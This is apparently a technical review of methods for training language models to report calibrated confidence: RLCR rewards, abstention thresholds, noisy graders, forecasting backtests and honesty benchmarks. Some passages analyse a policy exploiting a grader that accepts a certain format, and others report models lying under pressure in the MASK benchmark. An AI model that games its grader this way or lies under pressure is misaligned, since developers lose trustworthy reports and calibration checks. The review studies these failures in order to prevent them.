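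Scaling down the log score and keeping the confidence c away from 0 and 1 can make the score safe. Tan and colleagues found no loss of accuracy with a weight of 1/ln(202), about 0.19, and a minimum confidence of about 0.005.

Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee good training, however. One of their rewards gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. It strictly meets all three conditions, yet training with it produced 29.2% accuracy on hard DeepMath questions, compared with 41.9% for the right-or-wrong reward, possibly because improving a weak answer adds little reward. At p = 0.3, its expected reward is 0.05, compared with 0.09 for RLCR.

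Safe rewards can also differ in which mistakes they penalize more. RLCR penalizes overstating confidence by 0.2 exactly as much as understating it by 0.2. Tan and colleagues built families of rewards that penalize one of these errors less than the other, and the trained models mostly erred in the direction the theory predicts. A developer who considers overconfidence worse could use such a reward without giving the model an incentive to answer wrongly.

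### How well RLCR works

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO without its division by the standard deviation, sampling 32 responses to each question. The model reasons, gives its answer, analyzes what might be wrong with it, and then states its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. They trained one version on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, of which a third lacked one key paragraph and another third lacked both. They trained another on 15,000 Big-Math problems, keeping only those with numerical answers because grading errors on other problems could make training unstable.

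The table compares RLCR to training with a right-or-wrong reward, and to using a second model trained to judge the first model's answers. "Elsewhere" is the average over datasets unlike the training data, such as trivia and science questions.

| Training data and method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, right-or-wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
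| HotpotQA, with separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Maths, right-or-wrong | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Maths, with separate classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 52.5% | 0.33 |
| Maths, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 |
| Maths, RLCR after a warm-up | 72.2% | 0.08 | 0.78 | 43.8% | 0.18 |

RLCR nearly matched the accuracy of conventional training on both tasks and greatly reduced calibration error, without running a second large model. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Asking the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model still reached 0.09 when told to skip the analysis, and used fewer than half as many tokens.

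The fall in ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 is less impressive than it looks. The conventionally trained model was wrong 37% of the time but stated almost total confidence in nearly every answer, so its ECE equals its error rate. Stating 63% confidence every time would have brought the ECE to 0.

The Brier score, where lower is better, is a harder test. A model with RLCR's 62.1% accuracy would score 0.235 by always stating 62.1% confidence, and RLCR scored 0.21. The model therefore learned a little about which of its answers were right.

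Results with other models were weaker by this test. On HotpotQA, OLMo-2-7B trained with RLCR had a Brier score of 0.24, the same as a constant forecast, while Qwen3-8B scored 0.28, worse than a constant forecast's 0.24. However, a constant forecast requires knowing the accuracy in advance, which a model facing unfamiliar questions can't. On unfamiliar datasets, both models still had lower ECE with RLCR than with the right-or-wrong reward (0.20 versus 0.48 for OLMo-2 and 0.17 versus 0.29 for Qwen3).

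An average error of about 0.2 on unfamiliar questions is still large. On some of these datasets, the RLCR model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers to the same question added up to more than 1.

The warm-up version was first trained to imitate 500 uncertainty analyses written by a stronger model. It had the best calibration, but its accuracy on non-maths questions dropped sharply. When Damani and colleagues read its outputs, they found it often worked out the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt that warned against this raised accuracy from 43.8% to 49.8%. Most of the loss therefore came from a formatting habit picked up from maths, not from lost knowledge.

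### Thresholds and abstention

Users often need a decision more than a number: should the model answer, or say that it doesn't know? Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and scoring as follows:

- a right answer earns 1
- an abstention earns 0
- a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is

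p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p exceeds t. The model should therefore answer when it is more than t confident and abstain otherwise. A wrong answer costs 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9. (For t = 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

This rule and RLCR turn out to be closely related. Suppose the model doesn't know t and states a confidence c, and the user accepts the answer only if c is above t. Now average the score over all thresholds between 0 and 1, giving threshold t the weight 2(1 − t). The answer counts only for thresholds below c, so the averages are

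right answer: ∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 2c − c²

wrong answer: −∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) × t/(1 − t) dt = −∫₀ᶜ 2t dt = −c²

These are exactly the RLCR rewards, so RLCR trains a model to serve many users with different tolerances for error, giving more weight to the more tolerant users. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives the same reward this way. Weighting the users differently gives other proper scores. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward meeting their three conditions is a weighted average of this kind, plus constants that are at least as high for right answers as for wrong ones.

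Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on maths with rewards of this type. They measured how much the ratio of right to wrong answers improves when the model may abstain, averaged over all thresholds. On a set of hard competition problems, the logarithm of that improvement was 0.806 for their model and 0.207 for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5. The measure covers only how well a model chooses which answers to withhold, so a model that knows far less can still score higher. They also found that the value model in PPO, which already learns to predict the reward, gives a strong confidence estimate without extra training.

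#### Training a model to abstain

The most direct approach is to fix one threshold and reward abstention during training. Damani and colleagues tried 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer, which sets t = 0.5. On HotpotQA, accuracy was 62.1% when the model had to answer, the same as with RLCR, but its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.31. This makes sense, since the reward trains a model only to judge whether its chance of being right is above or below 0.5. Abstaining early in training can also stop a model from practising the questions it finds hard.

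*CalibraRL* (2026), a method for models that answer from retrieved documents, bases the reward for abstaining on how reliable the model is on each question, which it estimates from the right and wrong answers in the group. It also applies a Brier penalty to answers. A wrong answer always earns −1 or less, so the model can never earn a positive reward for one by reporting low confidence.

A single model that adapts to any threshold would be more useful. Wu and colleagues tried to train one by putting a random threshold t in each prompt and applying the threshold rule, but the model abstained about equally often at every threshold, and too often even at t = 0. They attributed this to noise from sampling so many thresholds.

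He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found a better explanation, which is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In a group with four wrong answers and four abstentions, the rewards are −1 and 0 at t = 0.5 and −9 and 0 at t = 0.9, but after the division the advantages are −1 and +1 in both cases. Normalization removes the effect of the penalty's size for the same reason that it cancels the backward correction for grader errors. The size still affects the advantages only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and these groups were rare and became rarer during training.

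Their method, RLEC, subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide. Without the division, a few prompts with high thresholds can dominate the update, because the penalty grows without limit as t approaches 1. RLEC therefore multiplies all the rewards for a prompt by (1 − t)ᵇ and raises b from 0 to 1 during training. The factor is always positive, so it changes how strongly each prompt affects training but not when the model should answer. Restoring the division made the abstention rates for different thresholds nearly identical again, which supports the explanation.

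Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased a 4-billion-parameter model's abstentions from about 19% to 49% across eight benchmarks. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still well short of the requested 90%. The shortfall was worst on obscure facts. On one set of short factual questions, a 30-billion-parameter version fell below the requested accuracy by 37 percentage points on average.

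He and colleagues also compared RLEC with RLCR, accepting an RLCR answer whenever its stated confidence reached the threshold t. They scored both by the threshold rule multiplied by 1 − t, averaged over thresholds. RLCR scored higher at 4 billion parameters (0.235 against 0.214) and RLEC at 30 billion (0.261 against 0.236). RLEC's clearer advantage is that it responded to thresholds in steps of 0.01, while the RLCR model stated confidences only in steps of 0.1. RLCR's advantages are that one response serves every threshold and that a user can see how close the decision was.

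### Variants and their costs

In theory RLCR does not reduce accuracy, because the best policy under its reward is also the most accurate one, but in practice any drop in accuracy depends on the model. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained several models on Big-Math and tested them on six maths benchmarks. Their method asks the model for a second number, r, its confidence that its reasoning is sound. It then subtracts λ(c − r)² from the RLCR reward if the answer is right and λr² if it is wrong, where λ sets the strength of the penalty and can differ between the two cases.

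| Model and reward | Accuracy, maths | ECE, maths | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, right-or-wrong | 56.9% | 0.40 | 47.6% | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Llama-8B (distilled from DeepSeek-R1), right-or-wrong | 59.5% | 0.35 | 40.5% | 0.53 |
| Llama-8B, RLCR | 52.1% | 0.29 | 42.1% | 0.28 |
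| Llama-8B, RL-ARC | 56.7% | 0.25 | 43.3% | 0.19 |

RLCR lowered Llama's maths score by more than 7 points, a much larger drop than in the original experiments. RL-ARC recovered over half of that loss and had lower calibration error in every column.

But the RL-ARC reward is no longer proper. If λ is the same for right and wrong answers, the best choice of r is p × c, and the best stated confidence is then

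c = p / (1 + λp(1 − p))

With λ = 1 and p = 0.5, this is 0.4. The reward encourages the model to understate its confidence, most of all when it is unsure. Models tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar questions, so a downward push lowers their calibration error whether or not they have become better at spotting mistakes. This push may fully explain the lower calibration error for Qwen2.5-7B, since its AUROC on unfamiliar datasets was 0.54 with both RLCR and RL-ARC. For Qwen3-8B, AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.69, and from 0.76 to 0.83 on maths, so the second number seems to have helped that model distinguish good answers from bad ones.

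Another option is to leave the answers alone and train only the confidence. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this with supervised fine-tuning. After the model has answered, it gives a probability to each possible confidence from 0% to 100%, and the training loss is the average Brier score under those probabilities. Minimising this loss puts all the probability on the percentage closest to p. The answer is already fixed when the score applies, so the model can't improve its score by answering badly.

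Averaged over five datasets, ECE fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for Llama-3.1-8B but only from 0.38 to 0.29 for Qwen2.5-7B. Damani and colleagues tested a similar restriction in reinforcement learning, applying the Brier reward only to the analysis and the stated confidence. Accuracy held at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08, but AUROC was 0.53 and the Brier score was 0.24, so the model had learned little more than its own average accuracy. Training answers and confidence together, as RLCR does, made the stated confidence much more informative.

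Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, alternate between the two goals. Their system proposes a diagnosis, states its confidence from 0 to 10, and decides whether to order another test. One phase of training teaches it the correct diagnoses directly, another rewards its confidence with a clipped log score, and a third rewards its choice of tests. The log score alone would favour wrong diagnoses stated with no confidence, so the system relies on the first phase to keep correcting the diagnoses.

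A single confidence is also a poor summary when several answers are plausible. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR to a list of answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier score across the list. On a medical dataset where several diagnoses can fit the same symptoms, lists of three contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 for three separate samples from an RLCR model, and took 510 tokens instead of 1,378. But the first diagnosis on the list was correct 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. On short Python exercises, by contrast, the first program was correct 48% of the time, up from 27%.

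## Scoring confidence against noisy or delayed answers

A model trained with RLCR learns to state the probability that the grader will accept its answer. With a perfect grader, this equals the probability p that the answer is right. With an imperfect grader, the two probabilities differ by an amount that a developer can calculate, and can remove if the grader's errors are random. When a model forecasts real events, the outcome is usually clear but arrives late.

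### What the model learns to state

The next derivation is original and doesn't come from a cited paper. Let z be the grader's verdict, 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection. Training sees only z, so the RLCR reward becomes

reward = z − (c − z)²

The grader accepts the answer with probability q = FPR + J × p. The algebra is the same as for a perfect grader, with q in place of p, so the expected reward is q² − (c − q)². The best confidence to state is therefore

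c = FPR + J × p

For the example grader, c = 0.1 + 0.7p.

| True probability of being right | Confidence that earns the most | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.135 | +0.085 |
| 0.60 | 0.52 | −0.08 |
| 0.95 | 0.765 | −0.185 |

The model overstates its confidence when p is below 1/3 and understates it when p is higher. Its stated confidence stays between 0.1 and 0.8, so a user who requires at least 90% confidence would reject every answer.

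Training a model to abstain when its confidence is below a threshold t has the same problem. Answering beats abstaining only if q exceeds t, so p must exceed (t − FPR)/J. With the example grader, a threshold of 0.5 requires p above 0.57, and a threshold of 0.75 requires p above 0.93. At 0.9, even an answer that is certainly right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average, so the model should always abstain.

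The errors don't change which answer the model should give, because the expected reward at the best confidence is q², which rises with p as long as J is positive. But they weaken the incentive to give it. Replacing an answer that has a 30% chance of being right with one that has a 60% chance gains 0.27 under a perfect grader and 0.17 under the example grader.

### Why the same grader hides the distortion

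Suppose a developer checks calibration on new questions with the same grader. The grader accepts 76.5% of the answers stated with a confidence of 0.765, 52% of those stated with 0.52, and so on, so the measured ECE is 0. If the three rows of the table are equally common, the true ECE is about 0.12. A model that stated the true probabilities would have a measured ECE of about 0.12, so this check would rank it below the miscalibrated model.

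Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, derive the same linear relationship for human annotators who make mistakes. They show that collecting more evaluation data doesn't remove the bias, and that a majority vote doesn't always remove it either. They correct for it by replacing each verdict z with (z − FPR)/J, the same backward correction used for ordinary rewards, before computing ECE. Among answers stated at 0.765 confidence, the average corrected verdict would be (0.765 − 0.1)/0.7 = 0.95, so ECE would show the gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

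This works only if the grader's error rates don't vary with the stated confidence. That could easily fail in maths, where hard questions may lead to both low confidence and answers in unusual forms that a rule-based grader wrongly rejects. The developer also needs to know the error rates, which generally can't be estimated from one annotator without true labels. Hanada and Futami prove that two annotators who err independently are enough, provided that the share of positive cases differs between high-scoring and low-scoring examples.

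*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports a similar distortion in classifiers trained on deliberately corrupted labels. With clean labels, average confidence was 6.6 points above accuracy, but it was 4.6 points below with 10% noise and 24.3 points below with 40% noise. At 10% noise, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 6.4%, close to the clean models' 7.0%, so ECE alone would not have revealed the switch from overconfidence to underconfidence. The noisy labels affected both training and a later calibration step, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. It also used ordinary supervised training, with one run at each noise level.

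Grading errors alone can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), an exact-match rule treated "Hazell" and "James Hazell" as different answers. Correcting these errors raised measured accuracy by four points for a DeepSeek model and three for Anthropic's Sonnet, and made both look much better calibrated.

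### Surrogate scoring rules

If the error rates are known, a developer can convert the trained model's stated confidence c into the probability p = (c − FPR)/J. This turns 0.765 back into 0.95. The conversion also magnifies rounding, so a model that states confidence in steps of 0.1 gives probabilities in steps of 0.14.

The other option is to correct the reward itself. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, show how to score a forecast against an unreliable stand-in for the truth. Let S₁ be the score that the stated confidence would earn if the answer were right, and S₀ the score if it were wrong. The surrogate score combines both:

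if the grader accepts: [(1 − FPR) × S₁ − FNR × S₀] / J

if the grader rejects: [(1 − FNR) × S₀ − FPR × S₁] / J

Take an answer stated with a confidence of 0.6. Under RLCR, S₁ is 2c − c² = 0.84 and S₀ is −c² = −0.36. With the example grader, the surrogate scores are

- acceptance: (0.9 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.36) / 0.7 = 1.183
- rejection: (−0.8 × 0.36 − 0.1 × 0.84) / 0.7 = −0.531

The averages match the scores from a perfect grader:

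- right answers: 0.8 × 1.183 + 0.2 × (−0.531) = 0.84
- wrong answers: 0.1 × 1.183 + 0.9 × (−0.531) = −0.36

The same is true at every confidence, so the best choice is c = p again.

For RLCR, the two formulas reduce to one, by an original calculation. The surrogate score is 2cu − c², where u is the backward-corrected verdict, 1.286 for an acceptance and −0.143 for a rejection. Replacing y with u in the original formula instead gives u − (c − u)². This still makes c = p the best confidence, but squaring u adds a penalty that is larger for right answers than for wrong ones. With the example grader, a deliberately wrong answer would then get a higher reward than an honest attempt whenever p is below about 0.14.

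Group normalization cancels the backward correction of right-or-wrong rewards, but it doesn't cancel this correction, which depends on c, because c varies within the group. Like the backward correction, this one adds noise, and Liu and Chen show that the noise grows as J shrinks.

The method rests on three assumptions:

- The developer knows FPR and FNR. If the example grader's FNR is 0.2 but the developer believes it is 0.1, the best confidence becomes 0.875p, and a model that is certain of its answer states 87.5%.
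- The errors are random.
- J is above zero.

Liu and Chen used human judgments and forecasts to test a version that estimates the error rates from other people's reports. Their test is some evidence that the scores work, but not that a language model can learn from such noisy rewards.

#### A format that the grader always accepts

Suppose an audit finds the usual error rates for the example grader, but its false positives are systematic. The grader accepts every answer in one format, which a tenth of wrong answers use. The following calculation is also original to this report.

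An answer in that format always gets u = 1.286, so its surrogate score is 2.571c − c². The score is highest at full confidence (c = 1), where it reaches 1.571. With a perfect grader, the maximum would be 1, even for an answer that is certain to be right. The uncorrected RLCR reward for the same exploit is also 1, so the correction increases the reward for the exploit.

If the policy learns the format, it will state full confidence in every answer, right or wrong. The grader will accept all of them, and calibration measured with that grader will look perfect. Surrogate scoring therefore has the same weakness as the backward correction, because both rely on error rates that the policy can change.

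### Learning from events that have resolved

Developers who train models to forecast real events usually backtest to avoid waiting for outcomes. They choose a question that has already resolved, such as whether a bill would pass by June, and show the model only information from before a cutoff date. They then ask the model for a probability and score it against the known outcome.

The Brier score and the log score are each safe to use alone here, because a yes-or-no question fixes the event being predicted, so the model can't substitute a deliberately wrong answer.

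*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model with a Brier reward on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, along with news headlines from before each forecast. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B on questions generated from news. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) let the model search for its own evidence during training.

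| Study | Training questions | Brier score after training | ECE, before and after | Brier score for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues (2025) | 10,000, plus about 100,000 synthetic | 0.190 | 0.089, 0.062 | 0.151 (market price) |
| Turtel and colleagues (2026), Brier reward | 7,076 | 0.165 | 0.110, 0.057 | 0.204 (always forecasting the average rate) |
| Afifi and colleagues | 2,113 | 0.254 | 0.185, 0.128 | 0.189 (market price) |

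Calibration improved in all three studies, but the accuracy results were more mixed. The 2025 model, which combined seven forecasts per question, beat OpenAI's much larger o1 (0.202) but was well behind the market. Afifi and colleagues report that their model beat Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0.256. Both models did slightly worse than always answering 50%, which requires no information and would score 0.25. The test used questions where market prices indicated uncertainty, and the researchers withheld those prices because models that could see them mostly copied them.

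Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post by the forecasting company Mantic, describes training GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 questions with a Brier reward. The model's score on questions from a forecasting tournament rose from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above the best general models. On this scale, 0 means always answering 50% and 100 means perfect foresight. Without research gathered in advance or Mantic's forecasting tools, training added only 3 points.

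These are all backtests. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), professional forecasters were still well ahead of individual AI systems on live questions as of May 2026, and most claims of parity relied on backtest results that nobody had reliably reproduced live.

#### The choice of scoring rule

Every proper scoring rule has the same best forecast, but training with different rules can produce different models. The 2026 study by Turtel and colleagues compared five rules. Training with the log score gave the lowest ECE, 0.043, and nearly the same Brier score as training with the Brier reward. A rule that puts most of its weight on forecasts near 50% gave an ECE of 0.095, not much better than the untrained model's 0.110. The main comparison used one run per rule, so the small differences could be due to chance.

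Open-ended questions such as "Who will be the next prime minister?" also require the model to choose an answer. For these, *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) added a reward for accuracy to the RLCR reward. Rewarding accuracy alone hurt calibration, and the RLCR reward alone discouraged the model from exploring answers to hard questions. The 8-billion-parameter model, trained on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles, matched much larger proprietary models.

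A small language model judged whether each answer matched the outcome, and it was at least 95% accurate in manual checks. If it accepted 5% of wrong answers and rejected 5% of correct ones, the formula for distorted confidence would give c = 0.05 + 0.9p, so even a model certain of its forecast would state 95%.

### One outcome is a noisy target

A correctly recorded outcome is still a noisy signal, though it doesn't bias the best forecast the way an erring grader does. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) gives the example of predicting whether a die will land on six. The right forecast is 1/6, but whenever a six comes up, a forecast of 100% gets a higher reward.

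Levy measured the effect with grade-school maths problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. One version rewarded the model for giving the answer. Another treated the answer as a percentage chance, drew a yes or no with that probability, and scored the model against the result. The model trained on random outcomes did nearly as well as the one trained on exact answers in one run, but in another it ended up closer to a model rewarded only for its format.

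Dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation makes this noise harmful. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and half of the forecasts in a group say 90% while the other half say 100%. The 100% forecasts score better by 0.01 if the event happens and worse by 0.19 if it doesn't, so 90% is the better forecast on average. But after the division, the 100% forecasts get an advantage of +1 nine times out of ten and −1 the other time, so training pushes the model towards certainty.

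This arithmetic is original to this report, but Turtel and colleagues (2025) found the pattern it predicts. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many of them exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 7.9%, but some outputs turned into gibberish or mixed English with Chinese. Penalizing such text made it less common.

Another remedy is to score the forecast against an estimate of the outcome's probability instead of the outcome itself. *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* (Singh, Reddy and Chopra, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to estimate a team's chance of winning during American football games. Rewarding the model against the actual result failed, but it became as well calibrated as the betting market when the reward used how often teams had won from similar positions in past games and the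 training updates excluded its written reasoning. A simple statistical table reached the same Brier score, so the model had probably learned little beyond the historical rates. This approach needs many similar past cases, which few political questions have.

Levy instead used current market prices as the target for 512 Polymarket questions, so the developer doesn't need to wait for the questions to resolve. A model with 1.5 billion parameters came closer to the market's probabilities than Claude Sonnet 3.5 did. But this test measures agreement with the market, and a model trained this way will also learn the market's mistakes.

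### Leaked outcomes, slow feedback and unresolved questions

Backtesting works only if the model can't find out what happened. The outcome can leak in several ways:

- The model may have read about the event in its original training data, a risk that Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, point out in their survey.
- A web page with an old date may contain later edits, and a search engine's ranking may reflect later events.
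- The wording of a question generated from a news article may reveal the answer.
- The choice of questions can leak too. If a question asks whether something will happen by December and has already resolved in March, the answer is probably yes.

Leaks make test scores too high, and during training they teach the model to look for clues that won't exist in real use. Chandak and colleagues found that training without removing leaks from the questions made the model worse at forecasting. They took news from fixed monthly archives instead of a live search engine, and showed the model only articles from at least a month before the resolution date. For their test set, Turtel and colleagues (2025) kept only questions originally due to close by the time they built the dataset. They also used each training question only once, because on a second pass the model would effectively have learned the outcome.

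Strict filters can also leave a model with very little recent evidence. Afifi and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites, removed results dated after the cutoff, and had another model inspect the rest. In one of their examples, about a possible meeting between the United States and Iran in June 2026, the filter rejected the first two pages the model tried to open, and a further search returned an article from August 2024. The model forecast a 20% chance of a meeting, correctly leaning towards no.

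The events also have to fall between the end of the model's original training data and the present. For current models that window is often only months long, and the 2026 study by Turtel and colleagues used forecasts of 7 to 90 days. A ten-year forecast can't be backtested with a model whose training data ended last year. Training on live questions avoids leaks but makes feedback slow, and the policy may have changed a great deal between making a forecast and receiving the reward for it.

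Developers usually drop questions that never get a clear answer. Chandak and colleagues' filter rejected 60% of candidate questions, most often because the article didn't clearly settle the answer. This keeps noise out of the reward, but the model gets no practice on vague or disputed questions, and good calibration on other questions may not carry over to them.

Surrogate scoring can help when an unresolved question has a stand-in for its answer with known error rates. *Replication Markets* (2020), a report on a project that asked people to forecast whether research findings would replicate, describes using the method this way and notes that the remaining difficulty is finding such a stand-in. One candidate is other forecasters' reports, which peer prediction starts from.

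### Confidence in each claim of a long answer

A biography or a medical explanation can contain dozens of claims, some right and some wrong, so a single confidence tells the reader little. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, trained two models with 8 and 9 billion parameters to put a confidence from 0 to 10 after every sentence. A judge model compares each sentence with supplied evidence and gives it a factuality score, also from 0 to 10. With both numbers rescaled to between 0 and 1, the main part of the reward is based on the average over all sentences of

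f × ln(c) + (1 − f) × ln(1 − c)

where f is the judge's score. The trained models were better calibrated than earlier methods that compare many sampled answers, and about 20 times faster.

For a given sentence, the best c under this formula is the average score the model should expect from the judge. This differs from the probability that the sentence is true because the judge may be wrong, the evidence may leave out a true fact, and the score f can fall between 0 and 1. If the judge reliably gives half marks to a sentence with one correct date and one incorrect date, the best confidence is 0.5. A sentence that is equally likely to be entirely right or entirely wrong also gets 0.5, so a reader can't tell the two cases apart from the confidence alone.

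The formula also affects what the model writes, because it gives the highest reward to sentences whose score is easy to predict. These include obvious truths, and obvious falsehoods to which the model assigns no confidence. Zhang and colleagues deliberately don't penalize a sentence just for being false, but they add rewards for informativeness and format, which should discourage the model from padding its answers with trivial statements.

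The chance that a whole answer is right depends on how the errors in its claims are related, as well as on the confidence in each claim. If ten claims each have a 90% chance of being true and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are true is about 35%. If a single misunderstanding is the only thing that could make any of them false, and it would make them all false, the chance is 90%.

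*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* includes a small audit of 100 biographical claims made by models with no special confidence training. Average confidence was 0.92 for the 83 claims that the evidence supported and 0.83 for the five that it contradicted. The models therefore tended to be less confident in false claims, but a reader who saw 83% confidence would probably still believe them. The evidence was insufficient to judge the other 12 claims, so the models' confidence in them could not be scored.

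## What honesty means when no answer can be checked

A scoring rule needs an outcome, even a noisy or late one. When there will never be an outcome, a developer can still ask a model to be honest, because honesty depends on whether a report matches what the model believes. To check this, the developer has to find out what the model believes, which is a different problem from finding out what is true.

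### Honesty, accuracy and abstention

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally distinguishes truthfulness from honesty. An answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if the model considers it the most probable answer. A model with limited knowledge can therefore always be honest even though it can't always be truthful.

Calibration is also different from honesty. A model that always states its average accuracy as its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't match its beliefs if it can tell its strong answers from its weak ones. An overconfident model can report its confidence honestly and still be badly calibrated.

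Yang, Chern and colleagues use a rival definition in *Alignment for Honesty*, where an honest model answers the questions it knows and declines the rest. They can't observe knowledge directly, so they approximate it by how often the model answers correctly. A wrong answer that the model believes then counts against it, and a model that never declines scores 50% whatever it believes. The measure may help reduce made-up answers, but it requires an answer key.

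### What it means for a model to believe something

*Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that being false is enough to make a belief defective. It asks whether a language model has any internal states that represent the world and are defective if they misrepresent it, or whether the model only predicts text.

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) treat a system as having a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps predict what the system does. This works fairly well for animals because we know roughly what they want. We are much less certain about a language model's goals, and in a conversation its words are nearly all of its behaviour. If it later contradicts itself, there may be no other evidence of which statement it believed.

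Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, would look inside the model instead. They propose four tests for whether an internal representation counts as a belief:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right on settled questions that the model should know.
- Coherence: it gives the same verdict when a sentence is reworded, and its verdicts fit together logically.
- Uniformity: it works the same way across subjects.
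- Use: the model relies on it when producing output.

Passing one test isn't enough to show that a method detects truth. In earlier work, they examined probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. One method distinguished true sentences from false ones with over 80% accuracy, but this fell to between 40% and 60% once the data included negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". In most usable test sets, the true sentences are also the widely believed ones, so a probe could be detecting either property.

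### How MASK measures honesty

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) infers a model's belief from what it says when it has no reason to lie. Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. One prompt puts the model under pressure to misstate the fact. Neutral prompts ask about it three times, with two further indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. A judge model then extracts what each response commits to. The benchmark measures honesty by comparing the pressured statement with the neutral answers, and accuracy by comparing the neutral answers with the truth.

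The ten listed models lied in 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63.0% (Grok 2) of examples. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). These are early-2025 models, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the opposite trends are good evidence that accuracy can't be used as a measure of honesty.

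MASK would make a poor reward, however. Its honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, and neither evasion nor the lack of a consistent belief counts as lying. A model would therefore score 100% if it evaded every question or gave the same false answer in both settings. The benchmark also relies on the model having no incentive to lie when asked neutrally, and training on the score would create that incentive.

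Smith and colleagues also doubt that every response recorded as a lie is one. In one MASK scenario, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. Telling it to stop role-playing almost always worked in these scenarios. But when a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, the researchers found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. They think the prompt had changed what Gemini believed, in which case its false statement was sincere.

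Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, and its replies matched their labels 83.6% of the time. This suggests that the model usually recognised its statements as false. It doesn't establish that the model intended anyone to believe those statements, which the researchers' definition of lying requires.

### Four ways to lack ground truth

"No ground truth" can describe quite different situations.

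| What is missing | Example | An honest report | Meaning of a stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| An affordable check | Whether an obscure citation is real | The model's best answer and its doubts | A probability that occasional checks can test |
| A grader able to judge | Whether a complicated plan disables a camera | The same, including whatever the grader would overlook | A probability, but nobody can measure its calibration |
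| Access to the model's conduct or internal state | Whether it ran the tests, or why it chose an answer | What it believes it did, or why | A probability, if the question is definite enough |
| An agreed fact | Whether a tax is fair | Its settled view, or that it has none | Strength of conviction, which no outcome can score |

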